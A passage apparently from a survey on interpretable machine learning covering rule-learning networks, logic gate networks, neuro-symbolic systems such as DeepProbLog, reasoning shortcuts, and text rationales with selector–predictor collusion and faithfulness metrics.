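Here θ stands for the weights, η for the step size, Ȳ for the output of the rounded copy and Ŷ for the output of the continuous copy. Training measures the error of the rounded copy's prediction and uses the continuous copy's derivatives to decide which way to move the weights. Wang and colleagues call this gradient grafting. For example, if the link from "black crown" to a rule has a weight of 0.4, the rounded rule leaves out that condition. If the rounded rule misclassifies birds, training may push the weight past 0.5, which adds the condition to the rule. Rounding introduces no new error at the end, because training already measured the errors of the rounded model. The steps are still approximate, because the derivatives come from the continuous copy.

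On 13 datasets, RRL had an average rank of 2.77 among 12 methods, the same as LightGBM and close to XGBoost (2.69). LightGBM and XGBoost are gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. C4.5, a single decision tree, had an average rank of 8.23.

Wang and colleagues report the size of their models in links rather than rules. The five strongest rules they print for a bank's telephone sales have six or seven conditions each. The top one covers married customers with a balance between −122.5 and 2,606.1 who had fewer than five calls in the current campaign and bought something in an earlier one. More accurate versions also contain many rules with small weights, which Wang and colleagues suggest ignoring at first.

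### Formulas from a sparse network

Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, keep the network continuous but make it sparse enough to summarise. The inputs must be concept scores or other named features between 0 and 1. The method then works as follows:

1. Train the network with a penalty on the size of its weights, which pushes many of them towards zero.
2. Remove the weakest connections or inputs.
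3. Run the data through the network and round all inputs and outputs at 0.5.
4. Write each combination of inputs that gives the output 1 as an AND, and join these with OR.
5. Simplify the formula.

Suppose a network has learned to output 1 when exactly one of two concepts, c1 and c2, is present. The inputs (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3) round to (0, 1) and (1, 0), and both give the output 1. The resulting formula, (NOT c1 AND c2) OR (c1 AND NOT c2), is correct.

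How much of the network a person can read depends on where the program prunes it. In one version, every neuron keeps only a few inputs and gets its own formula, but this greatly reduces accuracy. A second version prunes only the network's inputs, which preserves most of its accuracy and gives the best formulas, although the hidden neurons have no individual meaning. A third leaves the network intact and prunes separately for each example, making it the most accurate and the least readable. According to Ciravegna and colleagues, these networks can classify better than decision trees and Bayesian rule lists while giving more compact explanations.

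The formula for a whole class gets longer with every new combination of concepts that leads to that class. The entropy-based method of Barbiero and colleagues, which produced the four-condition rule for the Kentucky warbler, therefore adds the most common combinations first and stops when accuracy on separate data no longer improves. Rare birds may then have no formula that covers them. With 20 concepts, the table of combinations also has more than a million possible rows. Most of these never occur in the data, and for any that don't, the formula may give a different answer from the network.

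### Networks of logic gates

Petersen and colleagues replace every neuron with a logic gate. Each gate receives two values from the previous layer through fixed random wiring. There are 16 possible functions of two yes-or-no inputs, including AND, OR and XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. During training, each gate holds 16 weights, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The gate outputs the average of soft versions of all 16 functions, weighted by these probabilities. After training, each gate keeps only its most probable function. The gates in the last layer are divided among the classes, and the network classifies an input by counting how many gates in each class's group output 1.

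This adds a second source of rounding error. Suppose that after training, a gate assigns probability 0.4 to AND, 0.3 to OR and 0.3 to XOR. For the inputs 1 and 0, AND gives 0 and the other two give 1, so the soft gate outputs 0.6. The final gate is an AND, so it outputs 0.

Petersen and colleagues found that most gates converge to one operation, and that rounding lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by less than 0.1%. The loss is larger on harder tasks. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) report a drop of about 3% and find almost half of the network unused. They add random noise to the 16 weights at each step, compute the output with only the winning operation, and take derivatives from the soft average. This removed 98% of the drop. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) instead commits gates to single operations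 gradually, based on the predicted effect of each decision on the task.

| Task | Gates | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK-2 (artificial puzzle) | 72 | 90.9% | decision tree: 70.4% |
| Adult (income from census data) | 1,280 | 84.8% | logistic regression with 234 weights: 84.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 384,000 | 98.47% | ordinary network: 98.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.12 million | 62.14% | best fully connected network: 74.3% |

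These networks are fast, and every step is exact logic, but they rarely work as explanations. The digit network has six layers of 64,000 gates each. Each digit's score combines the outputs of 6,400 gates in the last layer, and each of those gates can depend on up to 64 inputs. On the census data, logistic regression is equally accurate and easier to understand, because it is a single weighted sum.

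Adding layers does not reliably help either. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the 16 weights per gate and proposes an encoding that needs a quarter of the parameters and 8.5 times fewer training steps. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) uses a variant that also learns its wiring and the thresholds for numerical inputs. Training this variant to imitate an ordinary network raised accuracy by up to 15% on 20 tabular tasks, though the benefit varied by dataset.

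### Comparisons with boosted trees

RRL's near tie with XGBoost has not held up on larger collections of datasets. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) compared rule learners on 42 datasets from the CC18 collection and 38 tasks from TabArena. It also introduced a competing method, FLARE, a modern relative of the neuro-fuzzy systems.

FLARE divides each numerical feature into overlapping labels such as "young" and "middle-aged". Most of its rules have one condition and the rest have up to three. Each rule adds points to the score of every class, multiplied by the degree to which the rule holds. In one example, a 27-year-old's score for the class "earns at most $50,000" starts at −1.13. Living outside a family adds 1.79, being young adds 1.13 × 0.92, and a postgraduate degree subtracts 0.73. The remaining rules bring the total to 2.85, so the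 model predicts the lower income.

The table gives macro-F1 and AUC. Macro-F1 is the average over all classes of a score that combines missed and false detections. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Model | CC18 (macro-F1) | TabArena (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| RRL | 70.0 | 0.767 |
| FLARE, about 33 rules | 74.0 | 0.794 |
| FLARE, up to 960 rules | 77.7 | 0.825 |
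| Logistic regression | 73.7 | 0.817 |
| XGBoost | 78.7 | 0.842 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 78.8 | 0.850 |

The large version of FLARE comes within about one point of the boosted trees on CC18, but it is further behind on TabArena. The small version, which a person could plausibly read, has 1.4 conditions per rule and does no better overall than logistic regression.

When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained FLARE in soft form and rounded to discrete choices only at the end, macro-F1 on CC18 was about eight points lower than with gradient grafting.

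A rule's presence in an accurate model is weak evidence that it describes a real pattern, because a model can predict well with rules that nobody selected for their content. The researchers generated 30 random trees, treated their leaves as up to 960 rules, and trained only the weights. The resulting model scored 72.2 on CC18, more than any published gradient-trained rule learner in the comparison. In artificial tasks where the researchers knew the true rules, one version of FLARE classified perfectly whether or not it had searched for good conditions, but it contained exact copies of 90% of the true rules with the search and only 42% without it.

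### When a rule set stops being readable

Even in a model with many rules, a single prediction may depend on only a few. When FLARE used only the ten largest contributions to each prediction, macro-F1 on CC18 fell by one point on average, and by 0.3 points for tasks with two classes. With five, the average loss was 3.2 points. Ten rules can therefore give a fair local explanation, even when the full rule base is too long to read.

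The form of a rule also affects its length. Wang and colleagues point out that an AND of ten pairs, (a1 OR a2) AND (a3 OR a4) and so on, has 20 terms, but the same rule has 10,240 when written as an OR of ANDs, the form that logic explained networks produce. Ciravegna and colleagues suggest two to nine inputs per neuron, citing psychological research on human memory.

In a plain rule list, a matching rule determines the label. Rules in RRL and FLARE have weights, so a matching rule only adds points that other rules can outweigh, as the postgraduate degree did in the income example. One matching rule is therefore usually not enough to determine the label. *XNNTab* (2025), a network for tabular data, has a similar problem. It describes its learned features with rules found after training, but the paper acknowledges that some features get no rule and that many are active in each prediction.

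Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did not measure how well people understand the rules, or whether retraining from a different random start would produce the same ones. If it would not, two hospitals could train equally accurate models on the same patients and give their doctors different reasons for the models' predictions.

### Exact rules over badly learned concepts

When the input is a photograph, another network has to compute the score for "black crown", and a rule that uses that score is only as informative as the score itself.

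The bird experiments show how an exact rule can mislead. Ciravegna and colleagues, like Koh and colleagues, gave every photograph of a species the same attributes, so a network can infer the black crown from the species instead of detecting it. If it does, a rule that derives the species from the crown accurately describes the network's scores but reverses the order in which the network worked.

Results on skin lesions point to a related problem. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained FLARE to predict diagnoses from 12 concepts on a dermatologists' checklist, and tested it on concept scores from an image network. Rules learned from the true concepts had a macro-F1 of 35.1, while rules learned from the network's scores reached 45.4. The second set probably did better by adapting to the network's errors or by using leaked information, in which case the concept names in its rules no longer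 have the meaning dermatologists gave them. However, macro-F1 varied between runs, and logistic regression showed the opposite pattern.

Such rules still correctly describe how the scores combine, but only testing the image network can show whether a score tracks the feature it is named after.

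## Neuro-symbolic systems: a network that perceives and a program that reasons

The bird models learned from photographs whose attributes people had labelled. In a neuro-symbolic system, a person writes the rules in advance as a logic program, a network estimates which symbols apply to the input, and the program derives the answer. The training examples usually give only the final answer, so the network has to learn to recognise the symbols without labels for them.

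The program's derivation can serve as the explanation, for instance "the first digit is 1, the second is 2, and 1 + 2 = 3". A different reading of either digit changes the sum, so the derivation passes the test for built-in reasons. Like the bird rules, though, it starts from the symbols rather than the pixels. Such hybrids make up 45% of the studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed.

### Adding two handwritten digits

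*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduces a programming language of the same name for these systems. It extends ProbLog, a logic language in which facts hold with a stated probability, by letting a neural network supply the probabilities.

Its standard example is a pair of images of handwritten digits whose only label is their sum. The program has two lines. One connects the symbol "digit" to a network that gives each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The other defines addition:

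addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, N1), digit(Y, N2), Z is N1 + N2.

In words, images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit N1, Y shows N2, and Z equals N1 + N2.

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 for 1 and 0.1 for 2, and the second a probability of 0.8 for 2 and 0.2 for 1. The sum is 3 if the digits are 1 and 2, or 2 and 1:

P(sum = 3) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

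A sum of 3 has a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.18 for a sum of 2 and 0.08 for a sum of 4, so the system answers 3. The derivation 1 + 2 accounts for 0.72 of the 0.74, so it is the natural one to show the user.

### How the error reaches the network

If the correct sum is 3, the loss is −ln 0.74, or 0.30. The program calculates the probability with additions and multiplications only, so it can also calculate how that probability changes with each of the network's outputs. For any weight θ in the network, the chain rule gives

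dL/dθ = (∂L/∂P) · Σ_i (∂P/∂p_i) · (∂p_i/∂θ),

where L is the loss, P the probability of the correct sum and p_i the probability of digit i in one image. The program supplies the middle factor. For the first image, it is 0.8 for the digit 1, because a 1 needs a 2 beside it and the second image shows a 2 with probability 0.8. For the digit 2, it is 0.2. Ordinary network training supplies the last factor.

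Given that the sum is 3, the first digit is a 1 with probability 0.72/0.74 = 0.973. The network assigned this only 0.9, so training raises the logit for 1 in proportion to the difference, 0.073, and lowers the logit for 2 by the same amount. For the second image, the logit for 2 rises in proportion to 0.973 − 0.8 = 0.173. The same network processes both images, so the training program adds the two corrections.

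### Fewer examples and reusable parts

A longer paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019), compared the system with an ordinary network that sorts pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums. The table gives the share of correct sums on new pairs.

| Training pairs | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
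| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The ordinary network has to learn addition from the examples, while DeepProbLog only has to learn to recognize ten digits. But with 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's accuracy varied by about 25 percentage points between runs.

The digit network also works in other programs. Manhaeve and colleagues put the network trained on single digits into a program that adds two-digit numbers, and 93.4% of the sums were correct without further training. An ordinary network trained on 15,000 examples of the two-digit task reached 60.9%, and one trained on 1,500 reached 1.3%. DeepProbLog was also less affected by wrong labels. When random numbers replaced 60% of the training sums, it got 92.9% of new sums right, against 52.7% for the ordinary network.

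These comparisons favour DeepProbLog because a person gave it the rules of addition. This advantage requires correct rules, which are much harder to write for diagnosing a skin lesion than for adding digits.

### The cost of exact inference

Two digits have 100 possible combinations, two six-digit numbers have 10¹², and k yes-or-no symbols have 2^k. In the worst case, an exact answer requires adding up the probabilities of a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of symbols. This problem, weighted model counting, is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, where even finding one solution can be hard.

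DeepProbLog reduces computation by keeping only the facts relevant to the question. If the sum is 1, for example, it can ignore every digit above 1. It then compiles the remaining formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses intermediate results. The circuit depends on the sum but not on the images, so 19 circuits are enough for all single-digit training pairs.

In experiments by Manhaeve and colleagues, preparing a circuit for digit addition took 0.01 seconds on average, and running the network and the circuit took 0.002 seconds. For a simplified poker game with four images of cards, the times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. Compilation helps when a formula has a lot of shared structure, but some formulas have no compact circuit, so several later systems approximate the sum.

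### Rules as a soft penalty

Logic Tensor Networks avoid the sum over all combinations. They turn the rules into soft logic formulas (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*). The loss is 1 minus the average degree to which the training examples satisfy the rules.

For the same two images, the soft OR of the two readings gives 0.72 + 0.02 − 0.72 × 0.02 = 0.726, so the loss is 0.274. The exact probability is 0.74. The values differ because the soft OR formula allows for both readings being true at once, which is impossible.

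The wording of a rule can also affect its degree of truth. "Yellow" and "yellow AND yellow" mean the same thing, but if yellow scores 0.9, the first is 0.9 true and the second is 0.81 true. For some rules, the values that satisfy the soft version best do not satisfy the original rule. Marconato and colleagues add that training with soft rules is more likely to get stuck at a poor solution than training with exact probabilities.

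After training, a Logic Tensor Network still uses the rules to pick the label that best fits the most probable symbols. A related method, the Semantic Loss, computes its penalty from exact probabilities but doesn't use the rules after training. Its network outputs both symbols and a label, which may contradict each other on new inputs. Such symbols give only weak interpretability, like the feature sets from sufficient subset training.

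Abductive learning works backwards from the correct answer. If the network reads two images as 1 and 1 but the correct sum is 3, the program looks for the closest pair that adds up to 3 and trains the network on it. Both (1, 2) and (2, 1) are one change away, so the program may choose the wrong pair.

### Learning the rules from examples

Evans and Grefenstette (2018) developed differentiable inductive logic programming for cases where nobody has written the rules. The designer supplies known facts, examples of what should follow from them, and templates for the form of the rules. The program lists the rules that fit the templates and gives them weights. Training then adjusts the weights until the rules derive the right facts.

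For example, suppose Ann is Bob's parent, Bob is Cleo's parent, and a training example identifies Ann as Cleo's grandparent. Two of the candidate rules might be:

grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Y)

grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z) ∧ parent(Z, Y)

Only the rule with two parent conditions derives the fact. If that rule has a weight of 0.4, the fact has a truth value of 0.4 in this simplified version, and the loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. Training shifts weight to this rule until a person can read it off as the answer. The number of candidate rules grows quickly with rule length, so the templates have to be narrow.

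A designer can also write most of the program and leave gaps for networks to fill. Manhaeve and colleagues did this with a sorting program in which a network decides whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the program was 100% accurate on lists of 64. An earlier system, differentiable Forth, was also 100% accurate on lists of 64 after training on lists of two or three, but only 21% accurate after training on lists of four.

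### Questions that become programs

In visual question answering, a system answers questions about a picture, so it needs a different program for each question. Yi and colleagues (2018) use one network to list the objects in the picture with their properties and positions, and another to translate the question into a program. Ordinary code then runs the program on the list.

A neuro-symbolic system would turn the question "How many yellow birds are to the left of the red one?" into a program with four steps: find the red bird, select everything to its left, keep the yellow birds, and count them. The result of each step is part of the explanation. If the answer is wrong, a person can check whether the network failed to detect a bird or the program selected the wrong side.

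Yi and colleagues train their object network on pictures with labelled objects. The system of Mao and colleagues (2019) learns colours and shapes from questions and answers alone. This saves a lot of labelling, but "yellow" then means whatever property leads to correct answers. Both groups tested their systems mainly on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, where listing the objects is far easier than in ordinary photographs.

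### Right answers from misread symbols

A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of meanings to symbols that still gives the right final answers. The simplest example uses images of two bits, labelled with their XOR (1 if the bits differ). A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets every label right:

| True bits | Correct label | Network's reading | Label from that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
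| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

More examples of this kind don't help, because each one fits both readings.

Manhaeve and colleagues ran a similar experiment with pictures of two coins, labelled "same" or "different". A separate network had to classify each coin as heads or tails. Of 100 training runs, 56 found no solution and 11 found the intended one. The other 33 found an equivalent solution, with heads and tails exchanged or the networks assigned to the wrong coins. When ten pictures also had a heads-or-tails label for one coin, 92% of runs found the intended solution.

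In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Marconato, Vergari and colleagues give a more serious example, a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". If the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still stops whenever it should, but it wrongly gives "red light" as its explanation for stopping in front of a pedestrian. If an engineer installs the same network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians. Hempel and Oppenheim would not accept the car's derivation as an explanation, because one of its premises is false.

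### Counting the wrong readings

Marconato and colleagues also derive a formula for the number of shortcuts a task allows. Let g be the true combination of symbols in an input, α(g) the combination the network reads instead, and β the answer that the rules give for a combination. Then

number of shortcuts = (number of mappings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1.

The 1 stands for the correct reading. The count includes only shortcuts that give each combination one fixed reading. When there are at least two ways to get all the answers right, a network can also mix them.

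For XOR, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to map the four combinations of bits to one another, and 16 of them preserve every label. One of these is the correct mapping, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to process each bit separately, the only shortcut that remains is the one that flips both bits.

When M combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of possible readings by M^M. Suppose a car may go only if the light is green and there is no red light and no pedestrian. Of the eight combinations of these three symbols, one means "go" and seven mean "stop". Even if the training data cover all eight, 7⁷ = 823,543 readings give the right answer every time, but only one of them identifies all the symbols correctly.

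The count depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the loss, and the kinds of reading the network can learn. Digit addition shows the effect of the data. If the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right. If the training data also includes 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, only the correct reading fits all the sums.

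### Tests for shortcuts

Accuracy on the final answers can't reveal a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues describe a program, countrss, that estimates the number of possible shortcuts before anyone trains a network. Takemura and colleagues (2026) instead use a logic solver to check whether the rules and data allow any shortcut.

The best test of a trained network is to compare its symbols with human labels. One measure, concept collapse, detects networks that merge several symbols into one, but it misses a network that swaps 0 and 1. Without such labels, developers can train several networks and compare their readings. Disagreement suggests a shortcut, but the networks may also agree because they have all learned the same wrong reading.

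### Remedies and their limits

Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive, and a flexible network may still misclassify combinations that nobody labelled. Designers can also add rules, such as one in the car's program that a light cannot be red and green at once. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will then break this rule whenever a pedestrian appears beside a green light.

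Another option is to train one network on several tasks. Marconato and colleagues suggest training a network on the products of the digits as well as on the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, and state that this leaves only the correct reading of the digits. But the network could still swap 4 and 5, because neither the sum nor the product depends on their order.

Requiring the network to reconstruct the image from its symbols prevents it from giving two digits the same symbol, since one symbol can't produce two different pictures. The network can still swap the symbols for two digits.

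*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses prototypes to reduce labelling. A few labelled examples define a typical representation of each concept, and the network assigns each new input to the concept whose representation is nearest. This works if examples of the same concept lie close together in the network's internal space. In the comparison by Marconato and colleagues, prototypes and full concept labels both prevented all shortcuts in digit addition and in two collections of simple shapes. On real driving images, neither method did, nor did the two other remedies researchers had tried.

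Where shortcuts remain, a system can at least indicate which symbols are doubtful. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) trains several networks to map inputs to symbols in different ways, then averages their predictions. If one network classifies a pedestrian as a red light and another does the reverse, the average is uncertain about both symbols but confident about green lights. Developers can then ask people to label the uncertain symbols first. Five to ten networks are enough in practice.

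A single network that treats its symbols as independent usually can't express this kind of doubt. For an XOR image of 1 and 0, it should give a probability of 0.5 each to (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it gives each bit a probability of 0.5 independently, it assigns 0.25 each to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have the wrong label. NeSyDM, a 2026 system, avoids this by filling in the symbols step by step, so later symbols can depend on earlier ones. It matches or improves on the averaging method with only one network.

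The problem gets worse when the system also learns the rules, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong reading. Even if the symbols are labelled, the system may still learn the wrong rules. Suppose a system must tell whether the sum of two digits is odd, and it correctly marks odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0. If its training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, the rule "first mark minus second mark" gives the right answer for all of them. For an even digit followed by an odd one, the same rule gives −1 instead of 1.

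### Language models that write for a solver

DeepProbLog's tests included word problems with three numbers each, containing sentences such as "Robert has 12 books". A network read the text and chose two arithmetic operations and the order of the numbers, and a program did the calculation. The system answered up to 96.5% of the problems correctly.

Language models can do this for much more varied problems. They translate a text into logical formulas or computer code, and a solver or an ordinary interpreter works out the answer. Anyone can check the solver's steps, but the translation those steps start from may be wrong.

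For example, the problem might be to decide whether a yellow bird in a survey must be a warbler, given that every warbler in the survey is yellow. The correct translation is "warbler → yellow", which doesn't let the solver conclude that the bird is a warbler. If the language model writes "yellow → warbler", the solver proves that the bird is a warbler, and each step of the proof is valid.

A solver rejects formulas with faulty syntax and can detect premises that contradict each other. The reversed rule has neither fault, so someone has to compare it with the original sentence. That is easy for two sentences but slow for a long contract or a large program.

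When the input is a picture, the language model's symbols can also be wrong. Marconato and colleagues cite work by Stein and colleagues (2025) in which models were asked to produce both the symbols and the program for a task. Some models invented symbols that did not match the input but still reached high accuracy. These errors resemble reasoning shortcuts but are harder to analyse, because there are no fixed rules from which to count the possible misreadings.

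## Text explanations: selecting words and writing justifications

A text classifier can explain a prediction with a rationale, a selection of words from its input. People already understand these words, whereas a logic program needs symbols that someone has defined and that a network can misidentify. A network can also write a justification in its own words, which is more flexible but harder to tie to what the network computed.

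### A selector and a predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, use two networks. A selector reads the whole text and chooses which words to keep as the rationale, and a predictor makes the prediction from those words alone. Their main data are beer reviews whose writers also rated the beer's look, smell and other aspects. For a look rated five stars, a good rationale would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

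Nobody marks the right words for training. The selector learns from a cost with three terms, where z_t is 1 if it keeps word t and 0 if not:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ_t z_t + λ₂ Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|.

The first term penalises a wrong rating, the second penalises every word kept, and the third penalises every switch between keeping and dropping. Lei and colleagues set λ₁ to values such as 0.0003 and λ₂ to twice that. Six neighbouring words in the middle of a review incur a penalty of 6 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.003. Six scattered words incur a penalty of 0.009, because they involve 12 switches instead of two. With ratings scaled to between 0 and 1, a network that reads the full text has an average squared error of about 0.009, so the penalties are large enough to matter.

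Keeping a word is a yes-or-no choice, so training has the same problem as with logic gates. To get around it, the program samples several selections from the selector's probabilities, computes the loss for each, and makes the selections with low loss more probable.

People had marked the sentences about each aspect in 994 reviews. On these reviews, 96% of the words the selector chose for the look rating came from the right sentences, compared with 81% for a network with attention weights and 38% for a linear model. For palate, the selector reached only 80%. The measure is lenient because it counts any word in the right sentence as correct, even "the". In the full collection, ratings for different aspects correlate strongly, so praise for the smell would help to predict the look rating. Lei and colleagues therefore had to train on reviews whose ratings diverged between aspects.

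The predictor never sees the dropped words, so they can't influence it directly. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) mentions this guarantee, known as certification of exclusion, as a particular strength of the design. But the guarantee covers only the predictor, since the selector reads the full text.

### Passing the answer in code

A selector that predicts the label itself can encode it in its choice of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a selector that keeps the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other. The predictor gets every label right and the rationale is as short as possible, but it explains nothing. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives the example of a selector that picks a comma for one class and a full stop for the other.

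Researchers call this collusion, although it requires no intention. The training objective rewards any selection from which the predictor can recover the label. According to *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023), nothing discourages a powerful selector from choosing implausible words unless plausible ones help the predictor more.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a selector called L2X to keep a single pixel of each handwritten digit, and the predictor still named 96.0% of the digits correctly. One pixel can't show the shape of a digit, but the selector can signal each digit by choosing a different pixel position. Jethani and colleagues also prove that one selected feature is enough to encode the label when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. Sufficient subset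 training has the same weakness.

To expose the code, they trained a separate evaluator to identify digits from randomly chosen pixels. Because the choice of pixels was unrelated to the digit, the evaluator could learn only from the pixels themselves. When given the pixels L2X selected, it identified 11.4% of the digits correctly, barely better than guessing.

Jethani and colleagues also describe a subtler failure, in which the selector leaves out a feature that determines which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, doctors look at heart imaging if troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is abnormal. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the relevant image, then pass on only that image. The predictor can infer from the kind of image whether troponin was normal, so the rationale omits it. On three artificial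 datasets with such a branching feature, L2X selected that feature for 24% to 62% of the examples, although it mattered in all of them.

Liu and colleagues argue that a code can arise even from random choices. They had a selector keep a random 10% of each beer review and trained a predictor on the result. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews but did much worse on new ones. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same fragments, which suggests they contained little real evidence. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a predictor can memorise meaningless patterns. A code may start this way, because the selector can then learn to supply the patterns the predictor has learned.

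### Making the code useless

One remedy, from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, is to add a third network that is trained to predict the label from the unselected words, and to train the selector to make it fail. If the selector keeps only a comma, the third network succeeds because all the real evidence is in the unselected words. The table shows the results for beer reviews with about 10% of the words selected. In two of the versions, the selector also receives the label that an ordinary classifier predicts from the full text.

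| Method | Accuracy | Selected words that people had also marked |
|---|---|---|
| Selector and predictor | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| With third network | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Selector also given a label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Selector given a label, with third network | 86.2% | 85.7% |

A classifier that reads the full text reaches 87.6% accuracy. Giving the selector a label brings accuracy close to that level, but the rationales become much worse because the selector can encode the label in its choice of words. The third network restores most of the rationales' quality but lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

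*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* instead trains selectors against each other. For each class, one selector picks out evidence in texts that belong to the class, and another picks out similar-looking evidence in texts that don't. Commas occur in both kinds of text, so the second selector can easily match them, and they stop being useful as a signal.

Jethani and colleagues use their evaluator as the predictor during training, and train it only on random selections so that it doesn't adapt to the selector's patterns. On the digits, this method reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network given every pixel. A separately trained evaluator classified 86.7% of the digits correctly from the method's selections. Two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the selected regions of 50 chest X-rays were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. This method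 had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

Liu and colleagues train an attacker to find words in a negative review that make the predictor output "positive". If the predictor has come to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker will find one. The predictor then learns to treat such selections as uninformative. For comments on appearance in beer reviews, with about 10% of the words selected, this raised agreement with human-marked words from 48.8 to 57.8 on the F1 scale, which penalises both missed and wrongly selected words.

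More capable networks have not solved the problem. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that selectors built on pretrained language models give worse rationales than older recurrent networks. Similarly, the best method from Liu and colleagues scored 57.7 with a recurrent network but 33.6 on the same task with BERT, a pretrained language model.

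Most of these comparisons use words that people marked, so they test plausibility. A selection that matches human choices is unlikely to be a code. But a network may also rely on words that no person would mark, and a faithful rationale would then have to include them.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, offer two measures of faithfulness that need no human marks. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the text x, and r the rationale:

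- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r), where the model sees only the rationale
- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r), where it sees everything else.

A good rationale has low sufficiency, because the prediction changes little when the model is given only the rationale, and high comprehensiveness, because the prediction weakens when the model is given the text without it. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower value means that the rationale is more sufficient.

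For example, a model might read the review "gorgeous colour, beautiful head, sour smell" and give "looks good" a probability of 0.95. This and the other probabilities in the table are invented.

| Rationale | Rationale alone | Everything else | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous colour | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| gorgeous colour, beautiful head | 0.96 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
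| sour smell | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.45 | −0.01 |

"Gorgeous colour" is enough for the prediction, but removing it changes little because the mention of the beautiful head supports the same label. Only the second rationale does well on both measures. The warbler classifier's two black marks posed the same difficulty.

DeYoung and colleagues apply these measures to methods that score every word, and treat models with a separate selector and predictor as faithful by construction. Collusion between the two parts can make such a model unfaithful, and some of DeYoung and colleagues' own results look like collusion. On the task of deciding whether a text supports or refutes a claim, the method of Lei and colleagues scored 0.719 when it also learned from human-marked rationales and 0.718 when it did not. When it learned without those rationales, the words it selected had no measurable overlap with the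 human-marked ones. A failure of training could also have produced this result.

The measures can also be unreliable because a text with words removed looks unlike normal text, and a model can react to the removal itself. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this with a wrapper that detects incomplete texts and handles them differently. For a task on medical trials, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, without changing the model's predictions on complete texts or the words offered as the explanation.

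### Justifications and the order of computation

A rationale consists of words selected from the input, so it can't include a reasoning step that the input leaves out. For example, "The man is playing a guitar" contradicts "The man is asleep", but neither sentence states that someone playing a guitar is awake. A written justification can add this step, but what it reveals about the network depends on the order in which the network produces the justification and the label.

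| Order | What the label depends on | What the design guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Label first, then text | The input | The text had no effect on the label |
| Text first, label from the text alone | The text | All evidence for the label passed through the text |
| Text first, label from text and input | Either or both | Nothing, since the network may ignore the text |
| Both from shared layers | The shared layers | Text and label have a common source |

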